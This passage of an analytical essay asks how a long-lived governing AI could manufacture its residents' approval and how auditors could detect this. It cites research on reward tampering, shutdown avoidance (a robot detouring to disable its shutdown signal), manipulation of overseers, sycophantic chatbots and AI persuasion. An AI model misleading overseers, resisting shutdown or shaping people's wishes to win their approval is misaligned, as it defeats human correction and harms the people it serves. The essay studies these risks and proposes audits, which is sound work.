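Armstrong and colleagues also note that a rule that humans can modify while the system is running will almost certainly be riggable. To avoid this, the makers would have to get most of the rule right in advance. This is a serious drawback for a steward meant to govern for centuries, because the people who discover the makers' mistakes may be unable to correct them.

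### Later work on incentives

Research since 2025 has tried to remove some of these incentives without giving up on correction. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) rewards each action when the system takes it, using an overseer's forecast of how useful it will be. The system never learns from what happens later. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, its measured scores were lower, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written.

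Under this approach, a steward would earn its reward when an overseer expects a school reform to do good, whatever the pupils say thirty years later. The steward would gain nothing by raising pupils who will be easy to please. It could still gain by misleading the overseer when the reform is judged, much as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes for chatbots. It would also miss good plans that the overseer can't understand. Eventually, the overseers will be people who grew up in the steward's schools.

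Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, deals with systems that resist having their goals changed. The method gives the system a free option to refuse any change, but scores every action as though it had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. Suppose a robot's direct route to its target is worth 10 and a detour to disable the shutdown signal makes the trip worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the possible scores are:

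| Route | Refuse shutdown | Accept shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 10 | 10.1 |
| Detour to disable the signal | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot goes directly to its target and accepts shutdown if someone requests it. Likewise, a steward would have no reason to use resources to raise people who will never ask it to change. It might still raise them for another reason, perhaps because they use less energy. Hudson warns that a system can prevent shutdown as an unintended side effect, and that whoever controls the channel for changes could use it for private ends. Residents could also have full control of that channel but never use it because they are content.

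Makers could instead separate forecasting from governing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes "consequence-invariant" training, in which nobody selects a predictor for its effects on the world, even indirectly by comparing the accuracy of different versions after release. The predictor can forecast what an action would cause, but *AI Safety* (2026) explains that causing it does not improve the predictor's training score. Such a system could supply the predicted approval scores for the habitat without gaining anything by making them come true. The proposal still has to address whether training could produce a dangerous predictor along the way. Even if the predictor is entirely honest, whoever reads the forecasts still has to choose between Open and Content.

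### Governing how wishes form

Some recent work treats changes in people's wishes as something to govern. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), current methods usually aim at a fixed set of values or at whatever a user seems to want now, so they don't account for changes in the user or in society. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) build on the decision processes with changing rewards that Carroll and colleagues introduced. They argue that an AI system that interacts with people will inevitably influence what they want, so its designers should decide what kinds of influence to allow.

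In their account, a person has preferences in several layers, from passing wants and practical goals to a sense of identity and lasting values. An AI should try to improve people's well-being within five constraints, which restrict how it may change them. A steward that chose Content could satisfy most of these:

| Constraint | What it restricts | Would it rule out Content? |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between the layers of a person's preferences | No, because placid residents have little inner conflict |
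| Reflective endorsement | Dissatisfaction with how things went, judged by the person's preferences at the end | No, because the residents are satisfied |
| Bounded influence | How far preferences move from where they would have been under a baseline policy | It depends on the baseline |
| Epistemic integrity | Growth in factual errors that affect preferences | Not if the steward is honest |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Loss of future options while the AI is unsure what people want | Probably not, because the steward designed the residents' wishes and can be sure of them |

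Reflective endorsement is nearly circular, since it relies on the preferences that the plan produced. Bounded influence therefore has to provide most of the protection against circular approval. At each time, the steward measures the distance between the preferences it expects under its own policy and those it expects under the baseline policy. This distance may never exceed a set limit, and its sum over the whole period may not exceed a second limit.

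Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how much people want beyond what they already have. Open residents score 60, Content residents 10 and Driven residents 90. If Open is the baseline and the limit at any one time is 20 points, the steward can't choose Content, which is 50 points away, or Driven, which is 30 points away.

The result depends on how the steward applies the rule. If it averages over the population, it could settle the habitat with 375 Content residents and 625 Driven residents. Their average is exactly 60, so the steward would appear to have had no influence. Comparing the whole spread of wishes would catch this. Limiting the sum creates a different problem. If the sum may not exceed 100, even a steady difference of 5 points reaches the limit in twenty generations, and after that the steward must return to the baseline. If the makers avoid this by restarting the sum each generation,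 with the current residents as the baseline, the steward can lower the score by 5 points each time. The score would fall from 60 to 10 in ten generations without the steward breaking the rule.

Kanwal and Tran present the proposal as a sketch and leave the limits, the measure of distance and the baseline open. They suggest that the right baseline varies, and that it might be minimal intervention in some cases and a human tutor in the case of an AI tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's preferences are already developing under discrimination, addiction or violence. An auditor would need to know who chose the baseline and whether they knew beforehand which plans it would allow.

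Kanwal and Tran also separate what the AI does from the setting it acts in, such as how an interface presents choices. Designers and institutions control the setting, so an auditor can ask how much of a change in people's wishes came from the AI and how much from the setting. This distinction is useful for a chatbot made by one company and regulated by a government. It is less useful for a steward that runs the schools, the media and the housing office, because the steward controls the setting as well.

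### Leaving decisions to parents and communities

The makers could limit that control by keeping some decisions away from the steward. In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" that would let parents choose their children's traits within moral limits. He thought its great virtue was that nobody would decide centrally what future people should be like. If many parents choose, their children will probably differ in temperament, and the steward can't select a whole population to approve of the habitat. The children's approval would then be better evidence that the habitat is good.

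Dispersed choices can still lead to an outcome that few people wanted. Present people prefer Open to Driven by 70 to 50, but each couple may want its own child to be a little more ambitious than the neighbors' children. If they all act on this, the habitat ends up close to Driven and no child has gained an advantage. A steward could prevent this by limiting what parents may choose, but then it is shaping the population again. Even a steward that only pays for the clinics has influence, because paying for every treatment, paying for none, and paying the same amount towards each will lead to different children.

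The steward could also preserve several ways of life by dividing the habitat among Open, Content and Driven communities. This would help with L. A. Paul's vampire problem, because someone considering a change could talk to people who had made it and people who hadn't. People who had lived in two communities could compare them. Their comparisons would be biased, since people who move tend to have been unhappy where they started, but they would be better than a prediction about people who were never born.

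Somebody has to decide which ways of life to keep. Suppose one community follows the Heritage plan, and most of its young people leave because they hate it. If the steward lets the community disappear, later generations will have fewer alternatives to compare. If it creates new people to live there, it is producing people in order to preserve a custom. It could instead preserve the records and let volunteers revive the custom, which would at least not require anyone to be born into it.

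A right to leave protects people whose wishes the steward has failed to shape. Driven residents rate their own plan 65 on average, but someone who rates it 20 can move to Open. She can only really choose to move if she has transport, somewhere to live and skills that are useful in the other community. The political theorist Susan Moller Okin argued in 2002 that in many cultural groups, girls get less education and marry earlier than boys, so a formal right to leave helps women least even though they may need it most. A steward could make the right useless more gently, by raising people who never think of leaving. If nobody has left Content in eighty years, their upbringing may be the only reason.

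Exit also requires a place outside the steward's control. If one steward runs every community, moving from one to another doesn't get anyone away from it. To leave, an upload also needs someone other than the steward to provide a computer to run her.

The makers could require the steward to proceed in reversible stages. It might try Content with fifty residents before creating a thousand. A trial would reveal practical problems, such as an unexpected illness, while few people were affected. But creating someone can't be reversed. If the trial goes badly, the steward can stop creating placid people, but the first fifty will still exist, with needs and wishes of their own. A saved copy of an upload's mind from before an edit has the same limitation. The steward can run the old copy, but it would wrong the edited person if it deleted her to make room.

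The steward also needs a rule for when to move to the next stage. If the rule is that the fifty residents must approve, Content will pass. A better rule would set the conditions before the trial begins and compare every later stage with the starting point, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed. Reversal also depends on someone wanting it, and after three generations of Content, the people with the power to end the experiment may be its most loyal supporters.

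### Doing nothing is also a choice

These limits assume we can tell what the steward's influence adds to what would have happened anyway. In the habitat, a steward with a path-specific objective selects whichever upbringing the makers call the default. If the default is Open, it selects Open, as shown above. If the default is Content, it scores every option by Content residents' wishes and selects Content, which scores 98 to Open's 40. If the default is Driven, it selects Driven, which scores 65 to Open's 50. The circularity has therefore moved from the choice of plan to the choice of default.

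In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default. Designers can forecast what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, or hold it fixed at its present state. Each has a difficulty when the steward governs everyone:

- To find a policy they trust, the makers must already know of an acceptable way to bring people up.
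- The usual course of development is hard to estimate when no comparable society lacks a steward.
- Holding wishes fixed makes present people's wishes decisive, which lets in plans like Heritage.

Abstaining doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose the steward notices a fungus that will destroy the orchards where many young people work. If it treats the trees, these people stay in the countryside. If it does nothing, they move to the city, meet different partners and have different children. The steward didn't cause the fungus, but it knows what will follow from either decision. Unlike a human government that failed to notice the fungus, it can't say that it never chose between these populations.

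There is plausibly still a moral difference between making people placid and failing to prevent them from becoming placid. The difference also matters for the evidence, because people's approval is less suspect if the steward had no part in choosing the events behind it for their effect on what people want. But a steward that foresees everything can also shape people by choosing when not to intervene. Twenty separate decisions about whether to intervene give more than a million combinations, and the steward could look for the one that will produce the most contented population. A rule set beforehand for when the steward must intervene, such as whenever a food supply is at risk, would leave it less room to do this.

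Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that people who build a very powerful AI should aim for a future that is "great on its own terms". He says they should prevent disaster without locking in the moral opinions of today or of any one group, then leave the larger questions to a healthy process of moral growth. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago.

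A critic replied that no procedure for letting values change is neutral, because there are many such procedures, most of them bad, and choosing a good one will always reflect the chooser's own values. The critic thought this should be admitted but was no reason for despair. A defender of Soares answered that Soares wanted a future that had some basis in human values but did not favor the values of whoever operated the AI over everyone else's. The defender also thought it an open question how many arbitrary choices such a procedure would need, and expected few for the most important moral questions.

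The critic seems right about neutrality. The default in the habitat example is a choice of this kind, and the table gives no basis for making it. But the objection need not defeat Soares's aim, because one procedure can be fairer than another without being neutral. A steward that consults many people is less partial than one that enforces its operator's tastes.

The Roman example is weaker support than it appears. Another participant in the discussion observed that morality would seem to have steadily improved even if it had wandered at random, because we judge past morality by the values we ended up with. Content residents could likewise see their own history as progress, in which their ancestors overcame the error of the present people's restlessness. The example still shows why the Romans' descendants would object to a permanent Roman code, but not that any later set of values is better.

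The same participant raised the baseline problem with a case in which you decline to build an AI and someone else builds one ten years later. It obeys him, and he uses it to impose his whims on everybody forever. If leaving people alone means giving them the future they would have had without you, you should impose his whims yourself. Few people would accept that, so makers who appeal to what would have happened anyway must also explain why that outcome would have been acceptable.

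### Who gets a say before the decision

Democratic theory has a similar problem. Many democratic theorists accept that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But the political philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who may vote. So nobody can identify the people actually affected in time to decide who may vote.

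Suppose a city is considering a dam that would flood a valley. If the city builds it, the farmers in the valley are affected and should have had a vote. If the city rejects it, their lives go on as before, and it seems they had no claim to a vote. Now suppose the farmers' votes would decide the outcome. If they vote, the dam is defeated and they turn out not to have been affected, but if they don't vote, the dam is built and they turn out to have been wrongly excluded.

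Goodin concluded that the principle should cover everyone whom any possible decision might affect. This would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. Since that is hardly practical, he also considered limiting what a group may do to outsiders, so that it matters less that they have no vote. For example, a city could build dams as long as it doesn't flood other people's land.

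Limits on a steward's influence follow the same idea, but the farmers have an advantage over the habitat's descendants because they exist whether or not the city builds the dam. They can hire a lawyer and prove what they stand to lose. A steward choosing between Open and Content has no fixed group of outsiders it could promise to leave alone. Giving a vote to everyone who might be affected would bring back the problem with averaging over possible people, where adding a second placid population was enough to make Content win.

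## Checking whether approval was produced by the plan

If a steward can't consult everyone it might affect before it acts, an auditor has to rely partly on what people say afterwards. People may approve because the plan made their lives better (earned approval) or because it influenced which people exist or what they want (produced approval). Most approval is probably a mixture, since a steward can repair a reservoir and also teach pupils to be grateful for it, and a survey combines both kinds in one figure. To separate them, the auditor needs some idea of what people would have said if the steward had repaired the reservoir without giving the lessons.

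Economists have faced a version of this problem in studying governments that limited how many children people had or changed what children learned. Such policies can change which people exist, what people want, or how people rate their government. An auditor cares most about the ratings, but changes in the people or their wishes can also alter them.

### Governments that changed people

In 1979, China introduced a policy that limited most urban families to one child. To study its effects on behavior, Cameron, Erkal and colleagues recruited about 400 Beijing residents born either before the policy (in 1975 or 1978) or after it (in 1980 or 1983) for *Little Emperors* (2013). In economic games, those born after the policy were less trusting, less willing to compete and more reluctant to take risks. Xin Meng, one of the researchers, said in China Daily's *Single children 'little emperors'* (2013)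 that people who were only children because of the policy were also more pessimistic and less conscientious on average.

The one-child policy changed who exists, because many younger siblings were never born, but many of the only children in the study would probably have existed anyway, as the eldest of several. Cameron and colleagues wanted to measure how growing up without siblings had affected them, so the results mostly show changed wishes, such as a weaker wish to compete. The games didn't measure whether anyone approved of the policy. Some of the difference may also come from economic change, since people born in 1983 grew up in a richer and more commercial country than people born in 1975. The study helps to check this by including two birth years on each side of the policy's introduction, because a gradual change should also produce a difference between people born in 1975 and people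 born in 1978.

The government wanted to limit population growth and had no obvious reason to want less competitive citizens, so the change in their wishes was probably a side effect.

It is harder to tell whether the policy also changed how many children people want. China has allowed couples two children since 2016 and three since 2021, yet births have mostly fallen since a brief rise in 2016. A generation of only children may have come to prefer small families, but births are a poor measure of what people want, since a couple may want two children and be unable to afford a bigger flat. South Korea never limited families to one child, and its birth rate has recently been lower than China's. An auditor would learn more by asking people how many children they would ideally have, then comparing the answers of those who grew up as only children with the answers of people the same age whose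 families were exempt from the policy.

East Germans lived under communism from 1945 to 1990, with heavy state intervention and extensive redistribution, while West Germans lived under capitalism. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, treat Germany's division and reunification as a kind of experiment, because people did not choose their economic system. After reunification, East Germans favored redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for economic incentives, such as the fact that poorer people gain more from redistribution. It was largest among older East Germans, who had lived under communism longest.

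Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the two groups were becoming more alike, and calculated that the difference would take one to two generations to disappear. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that the difference remained 27 years after reunification and that convergence had slowed considerably. Evidence from people born after reunification suggests that East German parents had passed their views on. An auditor therefore can't assume that wishes produced by a government will fade once people are free of it.

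These studies show that wishes changed, and they come closer to measuring approval than the games in Beijing did, because East Germans were endorsing a kind of state like the one they had grown up with. But someone can want generous pensions without approving of the secret police. The cause of the change is also uncertain. *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of the earlier study, mentions both indoctrination at school and getting used to a large public sector. Selection may have contributed too, since millions left East Germany before the Berlin Wall closed the main way out in 1961, and those who stayed may already have been more comfortable with the state.

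The comparison also doesn't show who is right about redistribution. Capitalism may have shaped West German opinion as much as communism shaped East German opinion. A difference between two populations is evidence that upbringing influenced at least one of them, but an auditor needs other evidence to judge which influence was for the better.

The clearest evidence that a government can produce approval comes from Chinese schools. Provinces introduced new senior high school textbooks between 2004 and 2010, and *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) measured how the change affected students' political attitudes. Cantoni and colleagues first read government documents stating the reform's aims, then found the corresponding changes in the textbooks. They surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had studied the old curriculum and some the new.

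Yuchtman (2023), one of the researchers, explains that comparing older and younger students is not enough, because the younger students had grown up in different circumstances as well as used different textbooks. The researchers could separate the two influences because provinces adopted the new books in different years. Suppose, with invented figures, that average trust in officials was 50 among the last students in one province to use the old books and 60 among students a year younger, who used the new ones. In a province that hadn't yet switched, trust rose from 50 to 54 between the same two year groups. The 4-point rise presumably came from something that affected both provinces, which leaves 6 of the 10 points for the textbooks.

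The reform often succeeded in shaping attitudes. The economist Chris Blattman quotes the finding that students who used the new books trusted government officials more, were more skeptical of free markets, and had different views on democracy. The greater trust shows approval being changed, because reading the government's books led students to think better of the government. Nobody had selected these students before birth, and a one-year age difference could hardly have made them a different kind of people.

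There are two reasons to be cautious about this finding. First, politics was an exam subject, so some students may have answered the survey with what they had learned for the exam. Evidence about students' behavior was mixed. Second, a textbook can raise trust by teaching people something true. Blattman tells readers who might disapprove that Americans and Europeans have been doing the same thing for decades. An auditor would have to check the books for errors and omissions before deciding that the extra trust was unearned.

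| Policy | Changed people | Changed wishes | Changed approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's one-child policy | Yes, by preventing births | Yes, less wish to compete or take risks | Not measured |
| Communism in East Germany | Probably, but not measured | Yes, more wish for redistribution | In part, for an active state |
| Chinese textbook reform | No, or hardly | Yes, on markets and democracy | Yes, for government officials |

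In each case, researchers could find people the policy had never reached or had not yet reached. If a steward governs everyone, there may be no such people unless its makers plan for it.

### Assistants that flatter

Experiments with chatbots can test more directly whether people approve of something that serves them badly, because researchers can randomly assign each person a chatbot. Much of this work concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with and flatter their users too much.

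*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being someone in a dispute from an online forum, where readers had judged that person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply telling them they were either right or wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up either to endorse or to criticize what they had done.

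Across the three experiments, people who got the flattering answers rated themselves 62, 43 and 25 percent more in the right than people who got the critical ones, and were 28, 21 and 10 percent less willing to apologize or make amends. An earlier version of the paper, by Cheng and colleagues (2025), covers the first and third experiments in more detail. In both, participants rated the flattering answers 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the flattering AI again. People who had talked to the flattering AI called it "objective" or "fair" about as often as people who had talked to the critical one.

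In the first two experiments, there is good reason to think people were worse served, because outsiders had already judged the dispute. In the third, some participants may have been in the right, in which case a chatbot that told them so was giving good advice. The critical chatbot was also an extreme one, instructed to treat the user's behavior as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the preference for flattery may just have been a dislike of being condemned.

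Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, avoid the second problem by comparing flattery with neutrality. They assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Over three weeks, people with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as neglecting sleep. Those with the flattering chatbot felt more understood by it, and that feeling grew over time even though the chatbot didn't remember earlier conversations. Its advice was less considerate of other people and more focused on the user.

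They also became less satisfied with their dealings with real people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They spent no less time with others. The difference is small, but it shows how a plan can overtake the alternatives without improving, by lowering people's opinion of them. Content residents give both of the other plans low scores. An auditor should ask whether they do so because those plans would suit them badly, or because years of effortless comfort have made everything else seem like hard work.

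Letting people compare doesn't necessarily help. In another experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, all unlabeled, and then asked which one they would like to keep talking to. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6 percent. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Perhaps they wanted company more than advice, in which case it served them well by their own standard. But a steward would be wrong to take their choice as a judgment of the advice.

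Evidence from ordinary use supports this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers worked. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. Even the most common kind, a serious risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

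In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted false beliefs. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the assistant's advice in a way that went against their values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". These lower ratings are unsurprising, because the researchers used expressions of regret to help find those cases. The high ratings for conversations involving false beliefs are more useful to an auditor, since they suggest that approval can stay high as long as people don't notice what has happened. The researchers could not see how the same users would have rated a better answer, so the ratings do not prove that anyone preferred being misled.

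### Assistants that change opinions

An AI system can also change what people think without flattering them, for example by helping them write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) studies an assistant that suggests how to finish a sentence and always favors one side on whether social media is good for society. The paper cites earlier experiments in which biased assistants changed the opinions people expressed in their text and the opinions they held afterwards. Even an assistant meant to be neutral has to choose which examples and arguments to suggest. If citizens use a steward's software to write down their views of the steward, the software's suggestions may change those views.

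Reading can have a similar effect. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) describes an experiment in which 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed issues, some with an AI summary and some without. Seeing a summary moved people's attitudes, intended behaviour and policy support towards its position. Attitudes moved further when the summary was at the top of the page.

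Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of major international competitions. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity after a conversation. Professional fundraisers raised donations by about 7 pence per person, while an AI system raised them by 21 pence.

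People were poor at noticing when a persuader had misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. An auditor will therefore learn little by asking residents whether the steward has been honest with them, and should check the steward's claims independently.

The AI systems' effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. An auditor who surveys residents the day after a publicity campaign will therefore mostly measure the campaign's effect. The auditor could instead pick some residents at random, have the steward stop sending them messages about the plan, and survey them after ten months. That would remove the effects of recent persuasion but not those of upbringing, which can last for decades,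 as in Germany. Without such a pause, the fading offers little protection, because a governing AI can repeat its message every day.

The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. They made about 37 checkable claims in conversations with no limits, but only about 12 when the researchers held them to the length and speed of human messages. With those limits, they did no better than debaters who had practiced against them. This suggests restricting how much a steward may write and how fast it may reply when it defends its plan to an auditor.

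### Steps for an audit

An audit of approval could follow four steps:

1. Before the plan begins, write down what would count as success or failure, without mentioning approval.
2. Introduce the plan in some communities before others, and compare them.
3. Ask people whom the plan didn't produce to judge the results.
4. Count the people who leave, and ask them why.

The first step is to record the plan's expected benefits before it starts. Several of the chatbot experiments were preregistered in a similar way, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and methods before collecting data so that they couldn't search the results for a favorable one. For a new clinic, an auditor might record in advance that waiting times and infant deaths should fall. If they do and approval rises, at least some of the approval is probably earned. If approval rises but nothing on the list improves,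 the auditor should look for whatever else changed people's minds. The clinic may have helped people in a way nobody predicted, in which case the auditor can add that benefit to the list and test for it at the next clinic.

An auditor should also read the steward's plans, as Cantoni and colleagues read the government's. If the steward's notes for a school course list trust in the steward as an aim, higher trust among pupils shows that the course worked as intended but gives little evidence that the steward governs well.

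Comparison communities can separate the water from the gratitude lessons. Suppose a steward repairs the supply in some districts, introduces the lessons in others, does both in a third group and neither in a fourth. With invented figures, average approval of the steward might come out like this:

| | No lessons | Lessons |
|---|---|---|
| No repairs | 50 | 65 |
| Repairs | 62 | 77 |

Approval is 27 points higher in districts that got both the pipe repairs and the lessons than in districts that got neither. Repairs account for 12 of those points and lessons for 15, so more than half of the rise would have happened without the repairs. Some of the 15 points might still be deserved if the lessons explained real work that people hadn't noticed, which is another reason to check what the lessons said.

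Delaying water repairs for the sake of a survey would be wrong, but crews can't be everywhere at once, so the auditor can ask the steward to choose the order by lot. Comparing districts is harder when a plan changes who exists. If every placid embryo goes to one district, people there differ from their neighbors in both temperament and upbringing, and the auditor can't use a survey to separate the effects of the two.

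The online readers who judged the disputes in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were outside judges who had no stake in the outcome and hadn't talked to the chatbots. But their norms were mostly American, and a crowd from somewhere else might have judged some disputes differently. A steward's auditor could use present people, visitors and residents of other communities as judges, and would learn most where these groups agree. Outsiders can be wrong about lives they don't know, as many are about disability, so the auditor should ask them about particular results, such as whether the schools teach people to read a contract, before asking about the plan as a whole. The judges also need protection from persuasion, because if the steward is allowed to talk to them for as long as it likes, it may produce their approval too.

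The option to leave protects the people who use it, and the number who leave is also evidence about the plan. Many departures count against a plan, especially if the steward raised people to want to stay, but few departures are much weaker evidence in its favor. Most people in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues stayed with the flattering chatbot after trying two others, and a Content resident may never have tried anything else.

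Departures also distort average approval. Suppose 800 residents score a plan at 70 and 200 score it at 20, for an average of 60. If the 200 leave, the average rises to 70, although the plan hasn't improved and nobody has changed their mind. An auditor should therefore keep surveying people after they leave and include their scores. Otherwise, a steward could raise approval by making its critics uncomfortable enough to leave.

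### The approval gap

An auditor can also use predicted scores to check for produced approval before anyone lives in the habitat. The approval gap is a plan's self-approval minus the average score that the other resident groups give it. Open residents give the Open plan 75, while Content and Driven residents give it 40 and 50, an average of 45, so its gap is 30.

| Plan | Self-approval | Average from the other resident groups | Approval gap |
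|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 75 | 45 | 30 |
| Content | 98 | 17.5 | 80.5 |
| Driven | 65 | 37.5 | 27.5 |

Some gap is normal, since people tend to be attached to the life they know, but Content's gap is more than twice as large as either of the others. If the plan's main attraction were something like clean water, people raised differently would probably see its value and give the plan a fair score. But whatever makes Content residents so enthusiastic has almost no appeal to anyone else. The most obvious explanation is that the steward selected and raised the residents to like it.

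A large gap shows the auditor where to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the plan produced the approval. Monks might give life in their monastery 95 and the rest of the population might give it 15, a gap of 80. The monks may know something about silence and prayer that outsiders don't, or the life may suit only a few people and suit them very well. If the auditor finds that the monks joined as adults, after living elsewhere, and that those who disliked it left, there is little to object to. In Content, the same inquiry would lead the auditor to the steward's records of which embryos it chose.

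A small gap also doesn't show that a plan is good. Driven has the smallest gap of the three plans, but present people and Content residents both prefer Open. A plan that everyone scores at 20, including its own residents, has a gap of zero. The makers shouldn't tell the steward to keep the gap small, because the steward could do that by making residents less happy with their lives.

A steward could also shrink the gap without changing the plan by adding groups that like the plan to the comparison, just as it could skew an average over possible people. If the auditor counted the second placid population, which would give Content 95, among the other groups, their average score for Content would rise from 17.5 to 43.3 and the gap would fall to 54.7. Content's gap would still be the largest, but adding several more placid groups would bring it below Open's. The auditor should therefore leave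 out groups that are nearly identical to the plan's own residents.

The auditor can also measure the gap against present people's scores, which gives 5 for Open, 78 for Content and 15 for Driven. Heritage's gap is −75, because present people would love it and score it 85, while its own residents would hate it and score it 10. A large negative gap is therefore also a warning.

The auditor can survey people who exist now, but can only predict the scores of groups that the steward doesn't choose, because those groups will never exist. By contrast, the economists who studied Germany could compare people from both sides of the border, and the researchers who tested chatbots could question people in every group. Small trial communities could supply some real scores for the habitat, but fifty trial residents might not think like a thousand residents of a settled habitat.

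A steward that raises the residents can make its own forecast come true, so a correct prediction for the chosen plan is weak evidence that its other predictions are reliable. If the steward predicted that Content residents would give Content 98, and a century later they do, it may have adjusted their upbringing until they did. The auditor should instead have several forecasters with no control over the habitat record their predictions before the steward acts, somewhere the steward can't alter them.

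The auditor can then ask how wrong the predictions would have to be to change the result. For Content's gap to be as small as Open's, the other resident groups would have to give Content an average of 68 instead of 17.5. An error of about 50 points is possible, but forecasters who were that far off would be of little use. The gaps for Open and Driven differ by only 2.5 points, so the auditor should treat them as equal.
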